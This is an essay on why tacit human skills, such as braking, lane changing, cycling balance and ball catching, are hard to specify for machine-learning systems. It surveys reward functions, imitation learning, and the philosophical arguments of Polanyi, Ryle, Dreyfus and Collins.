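# Why unconscious human skills, such as a driver's reflexes, are hard to specify for machine-learning systems

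## Three ways to give a machine a task

A tacit skill is an ability that a person has but cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is a common example, and driving a car takes dozens of such skills at once. Tacit skills are a practical problem for engineers who build machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from data or practice so that no programmer has to write out every step. Such a program still needs a specification, a definition of what counts as doing the task. Engineers would naturally ask someone who does the task well to provide one, but that person often can't describe much of a tacit skill.

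An ordinary drive home involves many unconscious reflexes and skills. When the car leaves a tunnel and comes out into low sun, the driver's pupils narrow. As she nears a queue at the next lights, she lifts off the accelerator, presses the brake, and eases the pedal just before the car stops so that nobody lurches forward. Once the traffic moves again, she changes lanes. She turns the wheel slightly and then back, and in between she notices a van behind her hanging back a little and takes that to mean she may go. She does all this while talking to a passenger about dinner.

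### Reflexes, automatic skills and conventions

The narrowing of a driver's pupils is a reflex, an inborn and involuntary response to a stimulus.

Learner drivers have to think about the pedals at first, but with practice braking and steering become automatic skills, which need no conscious attention. According to *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018), a task becomes automatic when the same stimulus keeps calling for the same response. An object that grows rapidly in the windscreen nearly always requires braking, so that response becomes largely automatic. The brake lights of the car in front are a less reliable signal, since drivers often see them come on without needing to brake.

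Researchers can check this by giving drivers something else to think about, such as a phone conversation. Engström, Markkula, Victor and colleagues (2017) reviewed these experiments in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* and found that mental load reliably harms unpractised or variable driving tasks, while well-practised and consistent ones stay the same or improve. The 2018 paper shows both effects within a single action, using ten comparisons from earlier experiments in which a car ahead braked. Lines fitted to those results show mental load delaying the driver's response by about 40 milliseconds when the following gap is one second, and by about 900 milliseconds when it is three seconds. Engström and colleagues suggest that a distracted driver makes poor use of the brake lights and has to wait until the car ahead looms, which takes longer from further back.

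So a response that is automatic under some conditions may stop being automatic for the same driver when those conditions change. Keeping to a lane normally needs no attention, but *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* recounts that mental load began to make driving worse when Medeiros-Ward and colleagues added gusts of wind. Automatic responses are also not perfectly distinct from reflexes, since even human infants flinch from looming objects.

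The encounter with the van is a different kind of problem, because who goes first is often a matter of unspoken social convention, and the right action depends on what another person expects. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how people settle priority at roundabouts and four-way junctions by eye contact, small movements and timing. Barry Brown, who leads the research there, filmed self-driving cars at American four-way junctions. The cars stopped and waited a long time before moving, then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and stopped again.

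University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises an earlier study by Brown and two colleagues, which drew on 18 hours of YouTube footage. In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb. The car slows, the adults wave it on, and it stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The car followed a good rule by stopping for pedestrians, but the adults had already signalled that it should go first.

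*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists yielding habits, lane-change etiquette and degrees of assertiveness among the driving norms that vary across cities and cultures. Creeping forward half a metre may mean something different in Naples than in Stockholm, even though the physics of stopping a car is the same in both cities.

### Rules, objectives and examples

Every form of specification results in a policy, the function a controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. A simple driving policy might take the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead as inputs and output a pedal position.

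The most direct way is for a programmer to write the policy as rules. The University of Waterloo's *Block diagram for cruise control* gives a very short example, in which the controller subtracts the actual speed from the desired speed, then accelerates if the result is positive and decelerates if it is negative. Anyone can read and check such a rule, but someone must first know the method well enough to write it.

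A second course leaves the method open and states an objective. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behaviour, and the learning system tries to maximise the total. A driving reward might give points for progress along the route and take many away for a collision. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation:

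R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is the current situation. Each φ measures a feature of it, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and each w sets how much that feature matters. The machine's task is to maximise the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the situations at successive moments and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. A policy that gains a second by cutting in but causes a crash five seconds later should therefore score badly if the penalty for crashing is large enough.

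Reinforcement learning is the usual way to find a policy that earns a high total reward. The system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts the policy to favour the actions that earned more. A simulated car that loses points for leaving its lane will weave at first and, after enough attempts, drive straight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's main attraction as its ability to find ways of driving that no human demonstrated or programmed.

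The third way is to supply examples. In behaviour cloning, engineers record what a human driver saw and did, then train a policy to predict the human's action in each recorded situation. Given thousands of approaches to a red light, the policy learns to predict how hard the driver was braking at each point. Nobody has to explain how to drive. People teach one another in roughly the same way, and Abbeel and Ng observe that it is easier and more natural to demonstrate driving to a young adult than to describe the reward function. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, instead uses the examples to infer a reward function, such as how much a driver cares about a wide gap compared with a high speed, and then looks for a policy that scores well on that function.

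A driving policy operates in closed loop when its actions change what it observes next. If it steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the left-hand line closer, and it has to choose its next action from there. A test on recorded driving is not closed loop, because the recording shows where the human drove, whatever the policy would have done.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use, such as when a policy trained on dry roads encounters snow. A policy can also cause the shift itself. Li and colleagues point out that a policy that departs from the behaviour in its training data will reach situations the data cover poorly.

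### What "hard to specify" can mean

Engineers who call a skill hard to specify may mean any of several problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

It is hard to write rules for a skill when nobody can state the method. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this problem when he said that we can know more than we can tell. In the University of Copenhagen account, Brown says that drivers handle the social side of traffic automatically, whereas a designer has to "describe everything we take for granted".

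Researchers can also work out the description by observing behavior instead of relying on drivers to supply it. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a car, both heading for the same crossing. Players could only speed up or slow down. They lost points for time spent changing speed, gained 50 for getting through first, and lost many points for a collision. Without asking anyone to explain the etiquette, the researchers compared good encounters with bad ones across 3,456 games and identified three principles: it should become clear early who will go first, one party should claim priority while the other gives way, and the party with the better position or speed should usually go first.

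Yang and colleagues then wrote these principles into the instructions of five large language models and tested them on moments from recorded games, where the human opponent could not react. The models coordinated better than they had with a plain description of the game. In a later closed-loop test with live players, a model built on the principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans had scored together. A game with two keys and a points table is very different from street traffic, partly because the points table supplied an objective that real traffic does not have. Still, a few sentences captured a good part of a convention that people follow without stating it.

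**The objective is hard to specify.** A designer who writes a reward function does not need to know how to do the task, but must define good performance precisely. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently write a reward function for driving well. They could easily list what matters, including a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. The difficulty was in weighing these factors against each other, such as deciding how many extra lane changes a slightly larger following distance is worth. They add in a footnote that the true objective may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but that this does not help until someone turns it into a function of the situations a car can be in.

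Merging onto a busy motorway is a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts with a reward for matching the speed of the traffic, but a good merge also requires keeping a safe distance behind one vehicle without cutting in too close ahead of another. Each added requirement means adjusting the formula again. In practice, engineers change the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, and a reward that seems right on paper can still produce unwanted driving.

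People can sometimes state the objective of a skill even when they cannot explain how they perform it. A racing driver may be unable to explain how she holds a car at the limit of its grip, but anyone can write down lap time as the objective. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has reached the level of human champions in racing simulators, although the designers also had to add penalties for collisions and unsporting driving. Parking also has a clear objective, which is to reach a given position and heading. Car following and lane keeping have well-defined objectives too, according to the survey, while merging, junctions and roundabouts require the car to negotiate priority with others.

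**Demonstrations do not specify what to do in new conditions.** A driver can demonstrate a task without stating a method or an objective, but a recording shows only what the driver did on one occasion. Abbeel and Ng note that blindly repeating an expert's path along a motorway would fail because the traffic is different each time. In a grid world with no cars, one of the simple methods they used for comparison repeated the expert's action wherever the demonstrations contained one and moved at random everywhere else.

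Modern systems generalise well from their examples, but the examples alone do not determine which generalisation is correct. Suppose that in every recording, the car ahead shows its brake lights at about the same time as it begins to look larger. A policy that brakes when the lights come on will fit those recordings as well as a policy that brakes when the car looks larger. If the car's brake lights have failed, only the second policy will brake.

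### Unconscious in people, simple for a machine

None of these difficulties arises just because people do something unconsciously. People shiver when cold without deciding to, and a thermostat can keep a room warm by comparing two temperatures. Cruise control is a closer parallel to driving, because it makes an adjustment that experienced drivers make unconsciously. On a hill, they press the accelerator a little further without working out how much, and they could hardly give the figure if asked.

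Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, do the job with one line of arithmetic:

throttle = 0.5 × (speed error) + 0.1 × (accumulated speed error)

The speed error is the desired speed minus the actual speed, in metres per second, and a throttle value of 1 means fully open. The first term responds to how slow the car is now. On its own, it would leave the car a little slow all the way up the hill, because it gives no throttle when there is no error. The second term adds up the error over time and keeps growing until the speed is right. In simulation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) reaches a slope of 4 degrees. The throttle goes from 0.17 to almost fully open, the speed falls short by less than 1 metre per second, and the car is back at the desired speed after 20 seconds. Murray and Åström also run the same two numbers, 0.5 and 0.1, on cars of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000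 kilograms.

On a steeper hill of 6 degrees, the throttle reaches its limit while the accumulated error keeps growing, so the controller holds the throttle open too long and the car overshoots its target speed. Adding a term that stops the accumulation when the throttle reaches its limit fixes this.

Murray and Åström started from the forces on the car, which are engine thrust, gravity, rolling friction and air resistance. They didn't need to interview a driver, because their formula doesn't model what happens in a driver's foot or brain. It works because a sensor can measure speed, the one quantity that matters, and because the closed loop corrects a poor choice of throttle as soon as the speed drifts. The driver supplies the objective as a single number. When she sees the queue at the lights, 20 metres per second is no longer the right number, and the controller cannot find a better one.

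## The argument from tacit knowledge

Cruise control works without any account of what a driver's foot is doing. For most of the history of computing, though, programmers automated a job by writing out its steps. A number of philosophers, economists and AI researchers argued that a job whose steps nobody could write out would have to stay with people. Put briefly, the argument runs:

1. People do many things whose rules they cannot state.
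2. To automate a task, someone has to state its rules.
3. Therefore these tasks resist automation.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the difficulty of specifying unconscious skills Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. Driving was often used as an example. Driverless cars now carry passengers through city traffic, so part of the argument must be wrong, or at least much narrower than it looks.

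### From Ryle to Autor

Much of the basis for this argument comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can also consult a rule well or badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't fit the case. If doing that well required another rule, and choosing that rule required yet another, nobody would ever act. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it.

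Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, gave the best-known example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and the centrifugal force pushes the rider back up. For a given lean, Polanyi noted, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. As a formula:

curvature = g × tan(lean angle) / speed²

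In this formula, g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and the curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. A rider who leans 5 degrees at 3 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is 42 metres. Cyclists roughly follow this rule without having heard of it. Polanyi argues that learning it would not help them, because nobody can do the calculation while balancing and the formula leaves out other factors that matter in practice.

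In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi added that thorough schooling in the theory of the motor car can't replace a driver's skill. He thought that people lose sight of the details of a skill because they are using them to attend to something else. In *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), the philosopher Charles Lowney illustrates this with a portrait made up of many small photographs. In his example, a viewer sees the large face only by looking past the small photographs, and loses it when she examines them one at a time. A driver likewise uses the pressure under her foot to attend to the gap ahead.

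Hubert Dreyfus applied this argument to computers in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart later described how a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, then starts to go by the sound of the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking about it. On their view, the expert has stopped using the beginner's rules rather than learned to apply them quickly and unconsciously. If they are right, even a programmer who interviewed her more skillfully would find no rules to copy.

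AI researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own failures. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1986 that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best". Two years later the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that perception and movement evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems difficult because people are still bad at it.

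Economists used the argument to explain which jobs computers change. In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that computers take over routine tasks, meaning those that follow a fully specified set of rules. The remaining tasks lie at both ends of the pay scale. Autor (2022) places expert judgement and leadership at the high end, and waiting tables and cleaning rooms at the low end. A hotel cleaner can assume that a soda can on the floor is rubbish, but that a perfume bottle probably fell there by accident. Writing rules for everything a guest might drop would take a very long time.

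The employment record fits the prediction. In the United States between 1970 and 2016, and in Europe between 1993 and 2010, high-paid and low-paid occupations grew at the expense of middle-paid ones, such as clerical and production work. For most of those years, however, programmers had to write the rules, so the figures cannot show whether the remaining tasks could be automated in other ways. Autor adds "until recently" when he says that machines have been unable to do abstract and interpersonal work. Levy and Murnane were less careful in a 2004 book. They thought a left turn across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules. They may still be right that nobody will write those rules by hand.

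### Who cannot state the rules?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged Ryle's distinction in *Knowing How* (2001), starting from grammar. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "she knows where to buy milk", and knowing where to buy milk is knowing the fact that a certain shop sells it. So, they argued, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. But a non-cyclist could watch a friend ride past and correctly think "that is a way for me to do it", so they added that the person must think of the method in a practical manner, one tied to doing it.

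Critics reply that this practical manner of thinking reintroduces the ability that Ryle was talking about. The dispute does not matter much to an engineer. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the driver knows a fact about braking, that fact may be "this is how to do it", where "this" refers to whatever her foot is doing at the time. She can say the sentence aloud, but no programmer could build a brake controller from it.

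The classic argument also has a more damaging logical gap. It starts with people who cannot state the rules of their own skills, but its conclusion follows only if nobody else can state them either. Polanyi himself supplied a counterexample when he wrote down part of a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that people have difficulty using the rule because their brains are too slow. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, a rider might have time to use it. Machines are fast enough on Earth, and Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, points out that they already balance bicycles better than people do, using gyroscopes and feedback. The cruise controller is a similar case.

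A better reason for thinking that nobody can state some rules is Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a rule does not contain the rules for its own application. Collins gives the example of not walking too close to other people in the street. What counts as too close depends on the country, the time of day, how crowded the pavement is and who the other person is, and any rule about those things will itself need interpreting. A driver told to "leave a safe gap" has the same problem in rain, or near a motorcyclist or a lorry with a loose load.

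This argument is much weaker against a rule whose terms a sensor can measure. A gyroscope measures a bicycle's lean as a number, so nobody has to judge what "leaning" means. Rules for balance and speed control therefore largely avoid Wittgenstein's regress, but a rule that requires "a polite gap" does not. To find out how much of driving falls into each group, we have to examine particular tasks, because knowing whether the driver is conscious of them does not settle it.

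### Does Moravec's paradox support the argument?

Researchers could in principle test the pattern Moravec described by rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting the results. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), nobody has done this. He thinks the pattern comes from the choice of tasks. AI researchers are interested in tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as playing football, and in useful tasks where the reverse is true, such as searching the web. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups produces a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

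The brightness example also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. A driver's pupils respond to light through an ancient, unconscious mechanism, yet a cheap sensor can measure light. Computer vision was once a standard illustration of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that people stopped using it after performance jumped around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that jump already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics processors.

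A weaker form of the observation is easier to defend. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. An engineer who assumes that gentle braking must be simple because every commuter manages it may therefore be wrong. But this weak correlation gives no reason to think that unconscious skills are generally harder for machines than other skills.

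### What learning from examples changes

The cat photographs also show that nobody has to state the rules. People label thousands of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. The labellers don't have to explain how they recognise a cat, because the procedure needs only the pictures and their labels.

Engineers had a crude version of this long before modern neural networks. In record-and-playback programming, a worker guides a machine through the motions of spraying a chair with paint, and the machine repeats them. Collins asks whether the worker has told the machine something explicit or whether it now has his tacit knowledge. Either way, he never had to describe his wrist movements. But a playback machine only repeats the motion it recorded, while a trained network also produces answers for pictures nobody has labelled.

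So the classic argument fails as it stands, but a revised version is harder to dismiss. A learning system doesn't need the rules of a task, but someone must still supply an objective or examples. If those leave out something that a skilled person responds to without noticing, training will not correct the omission. On this version, a tacit skill is hard to automate to the extent that people cannot find an objective or examples that capture what they cannot state.

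Suppose a driver slows down because the tyres sound different on a wet road, but has never noticed that she listens to them. She won't think to tell engineers building a driving system that it needs a microphone, so their recordings will show her slowing down correctly but not the sound that prompted it. With more recordings, or by comparing drivers who can hear the road with drivers who can't, the engineers might work out that she is responding to the sound.

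The objective can also be incompletely specified. Collins discusses a home bread-making machine whose designers watched a baker and learned that good kneading involves twisting the dough as well as stretching it, which was enough to mechanise the kneading. How dark the crust should be, or how much trouble a loaf is worth, depends on who is going to eat it, so the designers gave the owner a few buttons. Passengers in a driverless car could press a button for a gentler ride, but a cyclist alongside has no such control over the car.

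Dreyfus anticipated part of the revised argument. When he reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that neural networks do not need rules, but asked why a network should generalise from its examples as a person would. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, and he thought a network would pick out the likenesses that matter to people only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. That now looks too strong, since networks without bodies generalise well enough to recognise cats and follow roads. His question is still a good one, as the case of the failed brake lights showed.

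The revised argument is much weaker, since it no longer rules out any task in advance and allows difficulty to vary between tasks. People who can't explain a skill can often still recognise a bad performance. A driving instructor who could not write down the pedal movements for a smooth stop, for example, will notice a rough one. Engineers can use such judgements as another source of examples. Psychologists have run experiments on what skilled people can and cannot report.

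### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins thinks that writers on tacit knowledge have treated three different things as one. He distinguishes them by what stops people from putting each into words.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins encountered it in the early 1970s while studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he explains that much of what they learned only through personal contact was of this kind. A driving instructor who forgets to mention that she checks her mirrors also has this kind of knowledge, and she will say so if asked the right question.

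Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Balancing a bicycle is the main example, and working a brake pedal would be another. People cannot learn these skills from a description, but Collins regards them as chains of cause and effect that science could in principle describe and machines could reproduce. He finds nothing philosophically profound in them, and says they seem mysterious because we expect people to be able to say what their bodies do.

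Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals keep up with it by living there. Cycling through traffic takes this knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the custom differs between Amsterdam, London and Delhi. On his first visit to China, Collins was in a car whose driver crossed to the wrong side of an elevated motorway and left by the entry ramp to save a few hundred metres. Oncoming cars moved apart to let them through, and the Chinese passengers treated it as unremarkable. Collins also criticises the Dreyfus brothers' stages of learning for treating "traffic scenarios" as the same kind of skill as changing gear. He remarks that changing gear is much the same everywhere and that engineers have automated it, but that no equivalent device handles traffic scenarios.

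In his view, collecting examples would not be enough. A table of every past encounter between two people on a pavement would be "frozen history at best", since customs change and the table would not help a machine recognise which one applies now. Nobody knows how to build a machine that absorbs the habits of the people around it, because nobody knows how people do this. He calls this the socialization problem.

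### Did Collins say that computers would never drive?

Lowney reports that Dreyfus and Collins both claimed computers would never drive, or in Collins's case, never drive through traffic to a destination. For Collins's claim, Lowney cites two pages of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. There Collins compares driving habits in different countries and concludes that no written description can capture the right way to drive in each, which people learn only through experience. At the end of the chapter, he asks whether all collective tacit knowledge could become explicit and answers no, "at least, not in the foreseeable future". He was blunter in his reply to reviewers: "There is no prophecy in the book". He wrote that some genius might explain the social world tomorrow, though nobody would get there by small steps from what was then known.

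"Never" is therefore stronger than the book's conclusion, but readers had some excuse for the overstatement. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a 2010 blog post that recommends the book, contains a passage describing the conventions of traffic as "unknowable to any entity but humans".

Even the milder claim now looks doubtful. Narayanan noted in January 2026 that Waymo, the driverless car company that began as a Google project, had started testing on public roads more than 15 years earlier. Collins was saying around then that nobody could foresee how to build a machine that handled such conventions. Yang and colleagues' crossing game also counts against him, since a few written principles helped language models settle who should go first.

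Collins could still reply that people make up for what driverless cars lack. He calls a pocket calculator a "social prosthesis" because it appears to do arithmetic only when its users quietly make up for its shortcomings. Similarly, other drivers wait for driverless cars or go round them, and the family in Barry Brown's footage jumped back onto the pavement. But human drivers depend on the same help. By Collins's own account, each driver in Italy can be a little careless because all the others expect the unexpected.

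His argument about updating is more persuasive. If engineers have to keep collecting new recordings and retraining the car as habits change, he could say that the social understanding belongs to the engineers. An advantage of this reply is that someone could test it by moving a car to a city with different customs, giving it no new data and seeing whether it adapts, as a person who moves from London to Rome usually does. But it is also a retreat, because whether a machine can drive in traffic is a different question from whether it can keep up with local customs unaided, and a passenger who only wants to get home will mostly care whether it can drive.

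Lowney thinks neither man was really wrong, and he supports this by disputing Collins's view of what a working machine proves. Collins holds that a machine that performs a human skill shows the skill was explainable all along, because engineers can take the machine apart and say what each piece does. Lowney replies that they can't do this with a neural network, because the layers of units between its inputs and its output interact in ways too tangled for anyone to separate, much like a cyclist's skill.

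Driverless cars do not refute Dreyfus's claim that nobody could lay out a driver's skill as instructions, because engineers who train a network on examples have not laid it out. He was wrong, however, to assume that a computer needs the instructions. Engineers can copy the trained network into a thousand cars and inspect every number in it, but they can't tell from those numbers how it will behave at a junction, so they have to test it.

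### Rules that people can state

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, worries about the opposite mistake, which he calls "Polanyi's revenge". After learning from data succeeded at recognizing faces and speech, which people do without being able to explain how, researchers began to use it for tasks that people can explain. Kambhampati's examples include a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple, and companies that turn their standard operating procedures into data so that a machine can learn the procedures from it.

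Kambhampati objects partly because of waste and partly because of safety. A system that has learned everything from data is hard to inspect or advise. He cites a commercially approved program for detecting melanoma that could easily be misled by surgical ink marks beside harmless moles. A doctor could have explained in one sentence that the ink was irrelevant, but the program had no way to take advice. Kambhampati admits that nobody has a fully principled method for combining stated knowledge with learning.

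Still, much of the knowledge used in driving is explicit. Legislators have written down the speed limits and the order of priority at signed junctions, and textbooks give the distance a car needs to stop. A policy trained only on recordings of human drivers would have to infer the speed limit from the behaviour of people who often exceed it.

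## What skilled people can and cannot report

People learn rules for speed limits, but few learn one for steering through a lane change. A driver who had to come up with one might say that she turns the wheel towards the new lane and then straightens it, but a car that followed this rule would leave the road.

Turning the wheel left makes the car's heading, the direction it points in, swing left. Returning the wheel to the centre stops the swing, but the car still points left and keeps crossing the road at an angle. To finish the lane change, the driver has to turn the wheel right of centre, by about as much as she first turned it left, until the car points along the road again. Xu (2016), in *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control*, describes this as two stages of accumulation. The heading is the steering added up over time, and the sideways position is the heading added up over time.

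Suppose the driver steers left until the car has turned 3 degrees, then centres the wheel. At 50 km/h, the car moves sideways at about 0.7 metres per second. It crosses a 3.5-metre lane in roughly five seconds and continues into the next one unless she steers back.

### Changing lanes in the dark

Guy Wallis and colleagues found in 2002 that drivers changing lanes in a simulator leave out the second steering movement when they can't see the road. As Xu recounts, their first movement is as large and as long as the one they make with full vision, but they never steer back, and the simulated car runs off the road on the side of the new lane. A glimpse of a tenth of a second at the start of each movement restores normal steering. In 2007 Wallis's group asked drivers to produce the steering for a lane change and then for a corner, and the drivers made nearly the same movement for both.

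The group concluded that drivers misunderstand the steering wheel and act as if turning it slid the car sideways without changing the car's direction. Steven Cloete and Wallis later found a matching error when drivers swerved round an obstacle and returned to their lane. This manoeuvre takes three steering movements, but drivers who couldn't see made only two.

Another possible explanation was that drivers on a straight road just let go of the steering wheel, which tends to centre itself, and assumed the car would straighten out. Xu therefore used a circular road, where drivers have to keep the wheel turned. Twelve people with at least three years' driving experience each changed lanes 56 times with the road visible and 56 times in the dark, at a simulated 50 km/h. With the road visible, they finished about 1 degree off the direction of the road, which was no worse than their ordinary driving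 round the bend. In the dark, they were off by 41 degrees on average. The car pointed too far right after a change to the right and too far left after a change to the left, so the drivers had not simply misjudged the bend.

The error persisted when Xu and Wallis (2018), in *When flow is not enough*, replaced the darkness with optic flow, the streaming pattern that a moving observer sees, but gave drivers nothing to steer towards. In a separate test in Xu's thesis, however, people judged their heading accurately from such patterns.

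By contrast, in the earlier study *Precognitive Control* (1985), Godthelp blanked out drivers' view for one second during the first steering movement, and Xu reports that they coped about as well as with full vision. Xu attributes this to the view returning straight afterwards, which let drivers see their mistakes and learn from them. Wallis's group had found that drivers could learn to change lanes in the dark after several attempts if they saw the result of each one.

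### The same drivers in a real car

Xu then took the experiment to a driver training centre near Brisbane, using a Toyota saloon. He first screened 41 people in a simulator that did not move, and scored how completely they straightened the car:

return ratio = (largest heading − final heading) / largest heading

A car that swings out to 10 degrees scores 1 if it comes back to zero and 0.2 if it ends at 8. Xu excluded the ten people who scored 0.5 or more in the dark, and 17 of the others came to the track. These participants steered at about 45 km/h while an experienced driver in the passenger seat worked the pedals. For half of the 20 lane changes, shutter glasses blocked the participants' view until the car was back at the start, so they didn't find out how the attempt had gone.

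Without vision, these 17 drivers had averaged 0.16 in the simulator. In the real car they averaged 1.06, almost the same as their 1.07 with vision. Back in the simulator, their average fell to 0.31.

Their blind steering was still erratic. Each driver's return ratio varied more than twice as much between attempts as it did with vision, and the ratio does not measure whether the car ended up in the correct lane. But the drivers did steer back, and they were about as likely to steer back too far as not far enough.

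Most obviously, the simulator lacks the feeling of being pushed sideways. Wallis's group had already tried a simulator on a platform that tilted and rotated, without success, but such a platform cannot reproduce the sideways force of a car travelling at speed. In Xu's car, that force peaked at about a fifth of the force of gravity. He suggests that drivers expect two pushes in opposite directions during a lane change, and that without the first push they may not begin the second steering movement. He thinks the balance organs of the inner ear are the main source of the signal, though he couldn't separate their effect from that of the pressure of the seat and belt. The short test lanes made some drivers steer harder than they would on a normal road, so the pushes may have been unusually strong.

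Drivers know how to change lanes, despite the simulator results. They do it every day, and the 17 on the track did it blind. Part of their skill seems to be a response to felt motion, which they cannot produce when the motion is absent. They may also hold a false belief about steering, but that is less certain because Xu measured what they did with the wheel and did not ask them to describe it. In the comparison with cornering, too, drivers demonstrated the movement. Someone who mimes a lane change at a desk is missing the same pushes as someone in a simulator, so her mime could be wrong even if she has no theory of steering. An engineer interviewing her there would get much the same result whether the error came from a false belief or from the missing motion.

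Xu also screened for drivers who failed in the simulator, and the average for all 41 was higher, at 0.30. He suspects that many of the ten he excluded had heard about the research, since his laboratory had already tested more than 100 people at the university. If so, being told about the second movement may have been enough for them to produce it.

A small pilot study hints that the way people learn a manoeuvre also matters. Parallel parking, like a lane change, needs two opposite steering movements. Nine students wearing virtual-reality headsets parked a simulated car. Without vision, they usually attempted both movements, though their return ratios ranged from 0.16 to 3.06. Xu speculates that because parking is so awkward, drivers have to concentrate on the steering when they practise, and so learn more about it. But he ran the test at only 8 km/h, and the drivers failed the forward lane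 changes meant for comparison even with full vision, probably because they ran out of time.

### Catching a ball

Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes asked skilled people directly what they knew. They chose catching because researchers largely agree on how people judge whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball coming straight at them. A catcher watches the ball, and the angle of her gaze above the horizontal changes as it approaches. If the ball leaves the thrower's hand at her eye height and is going to hit her in the eye, then, ignoring air resistance:

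tan(gaze angle) = g × t / (2v)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the throw and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The right-hand side grows steadily until the ball arrives, so her gaze keeps rising, though more and more slowly. It rises even while the ball is falling, because the ball is also getting closer. The ball will land in front of her if her gaze starts to drop, and will go over her head if her gaze starts rising faster. Films of people catching balls show that they run at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze rising more and more slowly.

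Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, first asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew where to run to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics graduate student who was working it out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others credited "experience", and the rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight. Catchers can't be doing that, because they start running before the ball reaches that point, and they can't tell from where they stand when it does.

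In the second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five different throws. With half marks for partly correct answers, the students scored only 28% for a ball caught at eye level, but up to 98% for the other throws. For the eye-level catch, most thought their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and those who played for the university or at regional level did no better than the rest.

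Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from imagining the throw from the side, which happens to give the right result for a ball that drops short or goes overhead.

### Were the questions to blame?

Psychologists have long argued over whether such experiments reveal a lack of knowledge or just bad interviewing. David Shanks and Mark St. John wrote in 1994 that researchers have to ask about the information people really use and make a reasonable effort to draw it out. People might recognise a correct description they couldn't have put together themselves, or recall what they do only while doing it.

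Reed and colleagues designed their third experiment with this in mind. Nine students imagined catching a ball and chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze might move. They then caught real balls, having been told to pay attention to their gaze, and chose again immediately afterwards. For catches in front of the face, accuracy was 44% before the real catches and 53% after. Neither the multiple-choice format nor the real catch made a statistically significant difference by itself, but 53% is nearly twice the accuracy in the second experiment, so better questions probably help.

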